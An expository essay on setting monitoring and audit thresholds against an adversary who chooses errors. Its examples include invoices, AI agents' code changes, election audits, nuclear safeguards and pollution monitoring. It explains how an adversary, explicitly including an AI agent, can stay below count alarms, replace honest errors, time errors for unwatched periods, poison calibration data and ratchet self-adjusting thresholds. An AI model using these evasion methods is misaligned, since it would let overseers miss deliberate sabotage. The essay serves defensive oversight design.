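# Setting monitoring and audit thresholds when an adversary chooses the errors

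## How monitors and audits are set from natural error rates

Organizations use monitors and audits when they have more work than they can check in full. A monitor checks every item briefly and raises an alarm at those that seem wrong, while an audit examines a selection of items closely. Banks, factories, nuclear inspectorates and companies that let AI agents write software use one or both. They must decide how suspicious an item has to look before they investigate it, and how many items to audit. They customarily base these decisions on the rate at which honest people and working machines make mistakes. This has served industry well for about a century, but some errors are deliberate, and the people or systems that make them can adapt to the alarm.

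### Items, errors and alarms

Suppose a department handles 10,000 items of work a month, such as invoices or code changes from AI agents. An item is the unit that the overseer, whoever sets the monitor or audit, can judge right or wrong. An error is any item that is wrong. Some items go wrong by accident, as when a clerk swaps two digits or an agent misreads a specification. The share of items that go wrong by accident is the natural error rate. In this department it is 1%, or about 100 items a month. A chosen error is one that an adversary makes on purpose. The adversary decides how many chosen errors there will be, where they go, how large they are and when they happen.

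Most monitors give each item a score that rises with how suspicious the item looks. The score may be a simple measure, such as the gap between an invoice and the supplier's usual price, or it may come from a machine-learning model. The alarm threshold is the score above which the overseer investigates. A threshold can also apply to a count, such as the number of errors in a month.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false alarm rate is the share of honest items, or of honest periods, that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of chosen errors, or of periods containing them, that raise no alarm. Quality control uses the same measure for accidental faults. The basic setting for an audit is the audit rate, the share of items the overseer picks to examine closely. If the department audits 200 of its 10,000 items, the audit rate is 2%, and at the natural error rate those 200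 items will contain two errors on average.

### The threshold as a hypothesis test

Thresholds usually follow the logic of a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data fit an assumption. *The Logic of Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (Kensler, 2013) explains it through a criminal trial. The court presumes innocence (the null hypothesis) and rejects it only on strong evidence of guilt (the alternative hypothesis). For an overseer, the null hypothesis is that the work is honest. A false alarm (type I error) corresponds to convicting an innocent person, and a miss (type II error) to acquitting a guilty one. A higher standard of proof protects more innocent people but frees more guilty ones, so lowering one error rate raises the other unless the court gathers more evidence. A month without an alarm is like an acquittal in that it does not prove innocence.

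The procedure treats the two errors unequally. The tester fixes the false alarm rate before seeing any data, largely by convention. NIST's *Level of Significance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 as typical values. Nuclear safeguards work the same way. Inspectors compare the nuclear material recorded in a plant's books with the material actually there. Because every measurement is a little off, the difference is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything. In the usual test, described in the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors treat a difference as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average. According to the glossary, the false alarm probability is generally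 small, for example 1%, because inspectors have to follow up every discrepancy and want few false ones.

The miss rate can't be set by such a convention, because it has no value until someone specifies what there is to miss. In Kensler's worked example, a rocket lands 10 feet from its target on average, and the testers want to know whether the true figure is better than that. An improvement to 9.999998 feet would not matter to anyone, and no affordable test could detect it. The testers therefore ask the people who will use the rocket and settle on 0.75 feet as the smallest difference that matters. With a standard deviation of 1.5 feet and a false alarm rate of 10%, 19 launches give them an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. If the true improvement were 0.25 feet, the same 19 launches would detect it less than a third of the time. A miss rate always applies to a particular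 alternative, which in this example is the size of the improvement, so a single miss rate advertised for a monitor assumes a particular alternative even if none is stated.

The false alarm rate is also easier for an overseer to measure than the miss rate. Honest records are enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and most organisations have plenty of records they believe to be honest. Estimating the miss rate requires examples of what the overseer is trying to catch. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, which monitors the reasoning and actions of its AI agents, could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in open-ended real use.

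### What an alarm is worth when errors are rare

When bad items are rare, a good monitor's alarms can be nearly all false. If 100 of 1,000,000 items are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad items and flags 1% of good ones will raise about 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

| | Bad items | Good items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
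| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, which is under 1%. The cause is the base rate, the share of items that are bad before the monitor has looked at any of them. If the base rate is q, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, then the share of alarms that are real is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

When q is tiny, the term with f is much larger than the term with d. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real just under 1%, while keeping detection at 90% and cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 47%.

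Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how low a detector's false alarm rate would have to be on a small computer network. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 were bad. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson thought that staff would learn to ignore such a system, and he suspected from studies of power stations and paper mills that they would lose faith in it even if half of the alarms were real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

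The absence of an alarm is also easy to misread because bad items are so rare. In the table, 99.999% of the items without an alarm are good, but the figure would still be 99.99% if the monitor caught no bad items at all.

Overseers are under pressure to set high thresholds because false alarms take up staff time every day, while most misses go unnoticed. An overseer who adjusts a monitor in response to complaints about false alarms will tend to raise the threshold until the complaints stop.

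### The monthly count alarm

The department can also monitor the total number of wrong items each month. Assume that a check at the end of the month counts them correctly. How high must the count be before the overseer should look for a cause?

The standard tool in quality control is the control chart, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924. It plots a measure of quality over time, with limits that a process working normally will rarely cross. For counts of defective items, as Reynolds notes, the usual assumption is that items are independent and that each has the same probability p of being defective. The count among n items then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is np and its standard deviation is the square root of np(1 − p). With n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is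 9.95. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is 129.85, so a month with 130 or more errors triggers an alarm.

The choice of three standard deviations is a custom. If the counts followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest month would cross the upper limit with probability 0.00135. The custom is based on a risk of about two in a thousand for both limits together, a standard that NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls purely arbitrary. It says the right figure depends on how much risk the management will accept, and warns that skewed data cross the upper limit more often than a normal distribution predicts. In its example, where the average count is only 0.8, the risk is 0.009. The department's counts are much larger and only slightly skewed, and an exact binomial calculation gives a false alarm in about 0.2% of honest months, or roughly once in 40 years.

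Such an alarm is false even though all 130 errors are real, because they occurred by chance, with no adversary and no underlying change.

What the alarm misses depends, as with the rocket, on the alternative. Suppose that a new supplier or a faulty software update raises the true error rate and that it stays there. The binomial distribution then gives these figures:

| True error rate | Expected errors a month | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait for an alarm |
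|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (no change) | 100 | 0.2% | about 460 months |
| 1.1% | 110 | 3% | about 30 months |
| 1.2% | 120 | 19% | about 5 months |
| 1.3% | 130 | 51% | about 2 months |
| 1.5% | 150 | 96% | about 1 month |

The average wait for an alarm, in months, is one divided by the chance of an alarm each month. Quality engineers call this wait the average run length. They would like it to be infinite for a healthy process and a single period for a faulty one, but *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, points out that improving one usually worsens the other.

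This is a sensible approach to accidental errors. According to the same guide, Shewhart settled on three standard deviations because the best balance depended largely on the cost of searching for a cause that isn't there. Maghsoodloo describes false alarms as very expensive and disruptive to manufacturing, and gives this as the reason the charts keep them so rare. Misses are tolerable because a worn part's defect rate doesn't depend on where the engineers set the limit. If the rise is large, the chart shows it within a month or two, and if it is small, the extra errors are few. Accidental errors also fall on items more or less at random, so ten extra errors do about ten times the harm of an average error. Past breakdowns also give the overseer some idea of which rises are likely, so they can weigh the rows of the table against each other and judge whether 130 is a good alarm threshold.

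### States of nature and strategic choices

That last step assumes that nobody chooses the error rate, though it may be unknown and may drift. Researchers who study inspections start without this assumption, because the people being inspected may want to break the rules.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, consider a plant manager who can save money by letting waste run into a river. An inspector tests the water, and the test can err in both directions. This looks like an ordinary hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the manager acted legally and the alternative is that the manager did not. Rothenstein and Zamir object that the two hypotheses are "strategic choices" of the manager rather than "states of nature", so they use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In their closing discussion they add that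 the distribution of the inspector's measurements under illegal conduct may also be the manager's choice. Kensler's rocket testers could set the alternative hypothesis by deciding what difference mattered to them. An inspector can do the same, but that decision does not bind the manager, who may prefer a violation that the test detects poorly.

Reliability engineers have long studied how often to inspect a machine that might fail unnoticed. They usually assumed that the distribution of failure times was known and looked for the inspection schedule with the lowest cost. Rothenstein and Zamir describe a later model by Diamond that kept the problem but replaced the machine with an operator who chooses when to commit a violation. A fixed inspection date is a poor plan in that model because an operator who knows the date can wait until the inspector has left.

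The rest of this literature makes the same distinction between random errors and errors an adversary chooses. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing that becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide illegal actions. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes quality control and the prevention of random accidents because neither involves a strategic adversary, although it notes that some of the models are related.

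In the department's case, the first row of the table still holds when an adversary chooses the errors. It describes honest months, which will raise a false alarm about 0.2% of the time whatever an adversary does in other months. The rows below it are no longer useful as a forecast. When errors came from worn parts and faulty updates, the overseer could check the records to see how often each row came up. An adversary who knows the alarm is set at 130 can choose which row the month falls in, and records of past accidents don't help predict that choice.

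## What changes when an adversary chooses the errors

An overseer can't forecast deliberate errors from past accidents, but can list what an adversary would be free to choose. Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA, for example, start by working out the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. In most monitoring and auditing, an adversary can choose how many errors to make, where and when to make them, how large they are, and how closely they resemble honest mistakes. A threshold set on honest data relies on an assumption about each of these choices.

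### What the adversary can choose

The monthly count alarm is designed for errors that occur by chance, but an adversary can keep the count just below 130 every month.

Honest errors also land more or less at random, so an average over the whole department describes them fairly well. It describes chosen errors less well, because they can all be in one supplier's invoices or in the one part of the code that matters. An adversary's errors are least likely to be caught where honest errors are common. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies how a radio transmitter can hide a weak signal in noise. It shows that when the noise level varies, the transmitter should put more of its power where the noise is stronger. In the department, that might mean putting errors in foreign-currency invoices, if clerks often get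 those wrong.

An adversary can make each error large, so that a few do great harm, or so small that the overseer takes it for noise. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, cite New Hampshire recounts in which hand counts typically differed from machine counts by 0.5% to 1%, and note that tampering in that range might look normal. In a two-candidate race with a margin of 1%, moving 0.5% of the votes in every precinct (voting district) from one candidate to the other would erase the margin.

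The best evidence on timing comes from air pollution. Many US monitoring sites measure particulates only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% where a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap. Little else follows a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain as anything but a response to the calendar. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient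 Air Monitoring* (2025), the agency's inspector general later found worse air during offline periods at nearly 36% of the intermittent sites, and suggested that polluters may be timing their peak emissions for those periods. When air is worse on unmonitored days, an average taken from the monitored days is too low, even if the instruments are accurate.

How closely errors resemble honest work matters most for monitors that score each item. If chosen errors score exactly as honest items do, the monitor flags both at the same rate, so with a false alarm rate of 1% it misses 99% of the errors. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes several that imitate normal conditions, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or taking material in amounts that pass as the ordinary measurement difference between the books and the plant. The list also includes a method that relies on timing,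 in which a state borrows material from another facility while inspectors are there.

### How many errors a count alarm can hide

The number of errors is the easiest of these freedoms to put a figure on. With n items and a natural error rate of p, an alarm z standard deviations above the mean has its threshold at

np + z√(np(1 − p)).

Honest work uses up np of this on average. The rest, z√(np(1 − p)), is room for extra errors. With z = 3 and p = 1%, it comes to:

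| Items | Expected honest errors | Room for extra errors | Room as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 30 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 300 | 0.03% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3,000 | 0.003% |

Each time the volume of work grows a hundredfold, the number of errors the adversary can hide grows tenfold, and the rate of hidden errors falls to a tenth of what it was. If each error does the same damage, the adversary can do ten times as much harm, but a manager who looks at rates will conclude that the monitor improves with scale.

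The room is only a rough guide to how many errors an adversary can add without setting off the alarm. An adversary who adds 30 errors to the department's month sets it off about half the time, just as a rise in the natural error rate to 1.3% would. An adversary who can see the honest count before the month closes can top it up to 129 and never cause an alarm. That allows them 29 errors in an average month, or about 350 a year, which is one reason to test running totals as well.

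The overseer can choose a smaller z. With the alarm at 115 instead of 130, the department would miss 30 extra errors only about 6% of the time, but about 7% of honest months would raise a false alarm. The square root of n stays in the formula whatever the value of z, because it comes from the scatter of the honest errors.

The same limit appears in covert communication, where a sender tries to transmit without a warden noticing. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple derivation. The warden measures the total power on a radio channel over n observations. Even when nobody transmits, that total strays from its average by an amount proportional to √n. The sender can therefore add only power of that order, or an ordinary power meter would reveal the transmission. The amount of information that gets through is also proportional to √n.

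Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that a better test would not help the warden. They measured the warden's performance as the false alarm rate plus the miss rate, which is 1 for a warden who ignores the data and guesses, and 0 for a perfect warden. The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart. For a weak signal, the relative entropy of one observation grows with the square of the signal's power, and the relative entropies of n independent observations add up. To keep the total constant as n grows, the sender has to cut the power of each observation in proportion to 1/√n, so the total power grows as √n. A sender who stays within this limit can keep the warden's sum as close to 1 as they like. A sender who tries to send an amount of information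 that grows faster than √n will either be detected or fail to get a readable message through.

Much the same is true of the department's count. If an adversary adds five errors a month, then by the normal approximation no threshold on a single month's count brings the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate below about 0.8, which is only slightly better than the sum of 1 expected from guessing.

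The law also holds for steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files. The survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that someone who hides data imperfectly in n images must keep the total amount hidden in proportion to √n to avoid near-certain detection. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* extends the argument to the size of a single file and reports experiments with three real hiding methods.

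In the radio theory, Ahmadi and colleagues let the warden first subtract every part of the signal that public information can explain, and they find that how much can be hidden depends on the noise left over. An overseer can do something similar by tracing errors to their causes. If the department can trace 75 of its 100 monthly errors to a faulty scanner and exclude them, the room for hidden errors at three standard deviations falls from 30 to 15. This works only if an adversary can't make chosen errors look like the scanner's.

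The warden must also know the normal noise level. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) recalls from earlier work that when this level is uncertain, the hidden amount can grow in proportion to n. Bash and colleagues explain that the warden then has no constant baseline for comparison. Suppose the overseer knows only that the natural error rate lies between 0.9% and 1.1%. That uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in either direction amounts to 10 errors in 10,000 items, which is less than the room of 30, but 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 items, which is more than three times the room of 300. At large volumes, the main problem is therefore estimating p.

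### Replacing honest errors

The square-root limit assumes that chosen errors are added to the honest ones, so it can fail even when the estimate is perfect. If the adversary does all of the department's work and makes hardly any accidental errors, they can make 100 chosen errors a month and the count will be exactly what the overseer expects. In 1,000,000 items they can make 10,000, compared with about 300 if they were adding to the usual honest errors.

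Two months with the same 1% error rate can have very different costs. If 100 honest errors cost 100 dollars each, the department loses 10,000 dollars. If an adversary replaces them with 100 errors that cost 10,000 dollars each, the department loses 1,000,000 dollars.

The theory of hidden messages has the same exception. A radio sender can usually only add to the warden's noise, but someone who hides a message in a picture can change the picture itself. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that this access lets the hidden amount grow in proportion to n, even when the warden knows exactly what to expect. But the hider needs a very good model of what normal pictures look like. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that nobody is likely ever to build a perfectly secure system for material as complex as digital media,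 because nobody has perfect knowledge of it. An error count is much easier to imitate than a photograph, because the adversary has only one number to match.

*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version. In its model, a controller sends instructions to a machine that may secretly do something else. The controller sees every state the system passes through but learns how well it performed only at the end. A controller who watches for long enough is certain to detect the machine's misconduct if it changes how often one state follows another, but cannot detect it by watching if those frequencies stay the same. In the paper's simplest example, a good action and a bad action lead to the same next states with the same probabilities but earn different rewards, so the machine can use the bad one indefinitely. To catch this, the overseer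 must observe something that differs between the two actions. The department could record the cost of each error and set an alarm on the monthly total, which would expose the million-dollar month but not a chosen error whose harm nobody records in dollars, such as a security hole in a code change.

An adversary that controls more of the work can replace more of the expected errors with deliberate ones. One clerk among fifty, handling 200 of the 10,000 items, would normally make about two errors and can replace only those two. If a single AI agent handles all 10,000 items and is more accurate than the staff whose records produced the 1% figure, it can replace nearly all of the 100 expected errors. Greater ordinary accuracy therefore lets an adversary hide more deliberate errors until the overseer lowers the expected rate.

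### The smallest harmful number

The overseer can avoid this problem by working out the smallest number of chosen errors, b, that would do the harm they want to prevent, and making sure they would notice that many, rather than checking whether there are more errors than usual. This number doesn't depend on the natural error rate.

For the department, suppose the company wants to prevent a monthly loss of 200,000 dollars, and a manager checks every invoice on which more than 10,000 dollars could be lost. An adversary who avoids the manager needs at least 20 bad invoices to cause that loss, so b is 20. The count alarm has room for 30, so it can't be relied on to prevent the loss even if the adversary replaces no honest errors. For code changes, b may be 1, because a single security hole can be enough.

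The IAEA uses a similar minimum, called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These amounts are the same however accurately a plant measures its stock, and whether a state takes the material all at once (abrupt diversion) or in many small portions (protracted diversion).

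Auditors can plan for b errors, the fewest that would cause the harm in question, even though an adversary could make more. Aslam and colleagues reason that an adversary who wants to escape detection will corrupt as few items as the goal allows. Further errors would give a random audit more chances to find one. An audit that is likely to find at least one of b errors is even more likely to find one of 2b.

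Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, reverses the presumption of innocence described earlier. His null hypothesis is that the announced election result is wrong, and the audit has to produce strong evidence against it. The error rate the auditor fixes in advance is therefore the chance of confirming a wrong result, whereas in an ordinary control chart it is the chance of interrupting honest work. Stark accepts that some correct results will need extra counting, because he considers that less serious than giving the office to the wrong candidate.

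### Deriving b from an election margin

Elections are a good case for working out b because the harm has an exact size. Aslam and colleagues take their method from a report by Dopp and Stenger. Suppose there are n precincts of equal size, the announced winner leads by a share m of all votes, and an adversary would change at most a share s of the votes in any precinct.

Say that there are 400 precincts with 1,000 votes each and that the margin is 1%. The winner leads by 4,000 of the 400,000 votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, since one total falls and the other rises. If s is 20%, the adversary can move 200 votes in a precinct and change the lead there by 400. To create the whole lead of 4,000, they have to tamper with 10 precincts. In general,

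b = mn / (2s),

rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 0.01 × 400 / 0.4 = 10. The size of the audit then follows from b and n.

Because b depends on the margin, the same audit rate can be more than enough in one election and far too low in another. California has required a hand count of 1% of precincts since 1965, and Stark calls this a reasonable check for gross errors and malfunctions. In the example, a random 1% is four precincts, which would include at least one of the ten bad precincts less than 10% of the time. Stark concludes that no flat percentage below 100% gives high confidence in all circumstances.

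### How much an adversary would dare

The margin and the number of precincts are public facts, but s is a guess about behavior. Aslam and colleagues write that the adversary "wouldn't dare" to change more than 20% of a precinct's votes. The idea is that a larger change would look so odd that someone would notice it without an audit. The answer is sensitive to this guess:

| Largest share of votes changed in a precinct (s) | Precincts needed (b) |
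|---|---|
| 5% | 40 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 50% | 4 |

Stark says the 20% cap could be reasonable in some circumstances but is hard to justify. He prefers to base the limit on what is possible. In a contest where each voter has one vote, the true number of votes in a precinct can't exceed the number of ballots delivered or the number of registered voters, and signatures in the pollbook usually give a tighter limit. In the worst case, all the true votes were for the reported loser. With two candidates, the error in the lead is then at most the limit on true votes, plus the winner's reported votes, minus the loser's reported votes.

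Suppose a typical precinct in the example reports 505 votes to 495 and has 1,000 signatures. The bound is 1,000 + 505 − 495 = 1,010 votes, so four precincts could account for the lead of 4,000. If the only limit is a register with 1,500 names, the bound rises to 1,510 and three precincts are enough. If nothing limits the number of missing or invented ballots, there is no bound, and one precinct could account for the whole lead. Good records of how many ballots went out and came back therefore raise b, even though they don't show who won.

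An overseer may also be able to cap the size of an unchecked error. The manager who checks every invoice above 10,000 dollars limits each of the department's unchecked errors to that amount, however bold the adversary is. A cap is harder to enforce in an election, because an official who wants to recount every precinct with a suspicious swing needs to know what the true result should have been.

If the overseer can neither prove nor enforce a cap on tampering per precinct, it has to guess how many precincts the adversary will tamper with. A cautious, low guess requires a larger audit. At the same level of confidence, an audit designed for four bad precincts (b = 4) has to cover about twice as many precincts as one designed for ten (b = 10). But if an audit is designed to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad precincts, and the adversary puts all the tampering into four, the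 chance of finding one falls to about 70%.

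## Measuring the natural error rate

An overseer who must not miss b, the smallest harmful number, also needs to know the natural error rate, because it determines how many false alarms there will be. If the department's rate is really 1.2% and not 1%, staff will have to investigate about two false alarms a year from the count alarm at 130, instead of one in 40 years. An estimate that is too high leads to fewer false alarms but gives an adversary more room to add errors.

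### Choosing the calibration data

The overseer estimates the natural error rate from calibration data, meaning records it believes to be honest. It can rarely prove that they are, so it looks for records that an adversary had little reason or chance to corrupt. It might use records from before anyone had a motive to tamper with them, work by people it already trusts, or work that someone else has independently repeated.

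Old records are a good guide to the error rate as long as people still do the work the same way. Ansolabehere and Reeves (2004), in *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations*, compared first counts with recounts in New Hampshire. From 1946 to 1962, when officials counted every ballot by hand, the two differed by 0.83% on average. In 2002 the difference was 0.87% in towns that still counted by hand, excluding one town, so the old rate had held for 40 years. It was 0.56% in towns that had switched to optical scanners. An official who applied the old rate to the scanners would have overestimated their errors by about half.

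The town left out was Bradford, where some first counts were off by as much as 20%. Including it raises the 2002 hand-count figure from 0.87% to 2.49%. An overseer who finds such an outlier should learn its cause before deciding whether to keep it, because a threshold high enough to allow for one disastrous count also lets a good deal of fraud go undetected.

Trusted workers provide honest records, but these measure only the workers' own error rate. A threshold based on that rate is too lenient for an AI agent that makes fewer honest mistakes than they do.

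Redoing the work independently is usually the best choice, because it measures errors in the work the overseer has to judge, but both attempts can contain the same mistake. Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Recounts*, studied two statewide recounts in Wisconsin. In the 2016 presidential election, 15 of the 72 counties reported no votes for unregistered write-in candidates in either the first count or the recount, most likely because nobody counted them.

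In Wisconsin, the error rate also depended heavily on what the overseer counted as an error. Within the smallest areas that reported results, the 2016 counts differed by 0.59% of votes, but by only 0.17% without write-in votes. A single rate for all ballots would therefore be far too generous for ordinary votes and far too strict for write-ins. An overseer also could not have used the previous recount, in 2011, to set a separate rate for each town, because towns' error rates in the two elections were almost uncorrelated (the correlation was about 0.06).

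The 0.5% to 1% range that Aslam and colleagues gave for tampering that might look normal comes from the New Hampshire study. The upper part of that range fits ballots first counted by hand better than scanned ones. Tampering of this size can look ordinary in any one precinct, but it is much easier to see in the total, because honest errors tend to cancel. In Wisconsin in 2016, the differences between the two counts came to 17,681 votes, yet the winner's lead changed by only 131. If an adversary had moved 0.25% of the votes in every precinct from one candidate to the other, the local differences would have averaged about 0.5%, which is unremarkable, but the lead would have changed by nearly 15,000 votes. An overseer who has redone the work should therefore record the direction of each error as well as its size.

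### How much calibration data is enough

Suppose the department redoes 2,000 items and finds 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. A common precaution is to use an upper confidence bound, which the true rate will rarely exceed. Here the 95% upper bound is about 1.45%. If that were the true rate, an alarm at 130 would go off in about 90% of honest months. An alarm based on the upper bound would be set at 181.

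This protects the overseer only against false alarms. If the true rate is 1%, an adversary now has room for about 80 extra errors, up from about 30. If the rate is as low as the 95% lower bound, about 0.66%, the adversary has room for about 114. The overseer should use the upper bound to budget for false alarms and the lower bound to work out how many errors an adversary could hide. If that number exceeds b, the department can redo more items. With 100 errors in 10,000 redone items, the upper bound falls to about 1.18% and the alarm to 151.

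These calculations assume that the natural error rate is the same every month. If it varies, because of a confusing new form or a temporary clerk, then 10,000 items from one month give a precise estimate for that month but a poor one for the next.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. They remeasure some of a plant's items and compare the results with the values the operator declared. Some measurement errors are random and differ from item to item. Others are systematic and affect every item in an inspection period equally, for example because of how an instrument was calibrated. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the inspectors estimate the usual size of both kinds of error from earlier inspections.

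Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, tested how much earlier data the IAEA needs for this. They simulated a plant with 200 items in which they knew the true size of every kind of error. The simulated inspectors wanted a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, with a 5% false alarm rate. The correct number of items to remeasure was 22, but the inspectors had to estimate it from a limited set of earlier measurements. The researchers repeated the exercise at least 100,000 times to see how far off the estimates would be.

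With only four earlier pairs of measurements, two from each of two inspection periods, the typical error (the root mean square) was 12.9 items. An inspector with an error that large might measure 9 items instead of 22. By the paper's formula, the chance of detecting the loss would then fall from 95% to about 73%, even if the false alarm rate stayed at 5%. Larger studies reduced the typical error to between 6.3 and 8.0 items. The lowest error came from taking 100 measurements in each of five periods, which Burr and colleagues consider unrealistically many.

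The uncertainty matters less when the falsification is large compared with the measurement error. In another simulation, the operator falsified ten items by an amount only slightly above the alarm threshold, and the estimated detection probability was uncertain. With much smaller items, the same falsification was far larger than any measurement error, and even four earlier pairs gave a fairly precise estimate.

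The effect on false alarms is just as large. *Setting Alarm Thresholds in Measurements with Systematic and Random Errors* (2019), a review from the IAEA and Colorado State University, considers an inspector with ten pairs of measurements from each of three periods. An alarm threshold 1.65 standard deviations above zero gives a false alarm rate of 5% if the standard deviation is known. But the inspector has to estimate it, and if systematic and random errors are equally large, the chance that the true false alarm rate is 5% or less is only 38%. To be 99% sure that the rate is 5% or less, the inspector has to raise the multiplier to 2.94. If systematic errors are four times as large as random ones, the multiplier has to be 4.23, because three periods provide only three examples of a systematic error.

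This precaution also makes detection harder. If the estimated standard deviation is exactly right, a falsification of 3.3 standard deviations would set off the alarm 95% of the time with a multiplier of 1.65, but only 64% of the time with a multiplier of 2.94. Data from more periods would let the inspector use a lower multiplier.

### Chosen errors in the calibration data

More data doesn't help if an adversary was already adding errors to the records. Suppose the department's natural error rate is 1%, but the adversary has added 50 errors a month for as long as the records go back. The overseer measures 1.5%, expects 150 errors a month and sets the alarm three standard deviations higher, at 187. If the adversary keeps adding 50 errors a month, the alarm will go off in about 0.2% of months. An alarm set from clean records, at 130, would go off in 96% of them. The higher threshold also lets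 the adversary do more harm, because it can add about 86 errors a month, rather than about 30, before the expected total reaches the threshold.

Chosen errors in the calibration data also weaken a monitor that scores each item. Such a monitor commonly compares a new item's score with the scores in the calibration data and raises an alarm if it would rank in the top 1%. With clean data, the false alarm rate is at most 1%. Suppose instead that 5% of the calibration records are chosen errors and that all of them score higher than any honest item. The top 1% then consists entirely of chosen errors, so the monitor catches only about one in five new errors of the same kind. It also raises almost no false alarms, which the overseer could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

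If the bad records in the reference data tend to score higher than the good ones, they lower the monitor's false alarm rate and make it worse at detection. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) analyzed this effect in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* and found it in experiments on nine datasets. They assume that nobody has designed the bad records to defeat the method. According to *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), the false alarm rate can exceed its limit if somebody has designed them to do so, or if bad records also enter the data used to train the scoring model.

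An adversary who can only add records to the calibration data can't raise the false alarm rate by much, so the greater danger is a threshold that is too high. To raise the rate as much as possible, they would add records with very low scores, which pull the threshold down. According to Bashari and colleagues' formula, if 5% of the records are added this way, a false alarm rate of 1% rises to no more than about 1.05%.

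If the overseer tries to solve this by deleting the most suspicious records before setting the threshold, some of the deleted records will be honest ones that merely look odd. Bashari and colleagues show that the threshold can then end up too low and the false alarm rate too high. They propose that people check a limited number of the highest-scoring records, perhaps 50, and delete only those that turn out to be bad. This uses their time efficiently because only records that score above the threshold can raise it.

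The method is less useful for the count alarm. Every chosen error raises the monthly count by one, whether or not it looks suspicious. A checker who confirms that an invoice is wrong may also still not know whether someone made the error on purpose. The department would do better to re-estimate the rate from work that the adversary couldn't touch.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Honest error rates change, so many overseers regularly recalculate their thresholds from recent records. This avoids many false alarms when the work becomes harder, but it also lets an adversary raise the threshold step by step.

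Suppose the department resets its alarm threshold every year, and an adversary who can see the honest count adds enough errors each month to bring the total to one below the threshold. In the first year there are 129 errors a month. The overseer treats this as the natural rate and raises the threshold to 163. In the second year there are 162 errors a month, and the threshold rises to 200. By the third year the adversary is making 99 errors a month instead of 29, without ever setting off the alarm. The overseer can prevent this by comparing each new estimate with the original one before adopting it. The first year's total would be 1,548 errors instead of the expected 1,200, which is about ten standard deviations too high.

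Other thresholds adjust to the volume of data. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) wanted to limit the alarms from about 2,500 detectors on a simulated computer network. The detectors produced about 1.6 million scores in under six hours, and their models changed with every new record, so nobody could have tuned each threshold by hand. A conventional setting, which flags the most unusual 0.3% of records, produced about 14 alarms a minute. The researchers wanted at most one, so every minute they divided that target by the number of records that had just arrived. With 5,000 records a minute, for example, the system would flag the most unusual 1 in 5,000. This method produced an average of 0.43 alarms a minute and didn't require anyone to know in advance how much data would arrive.

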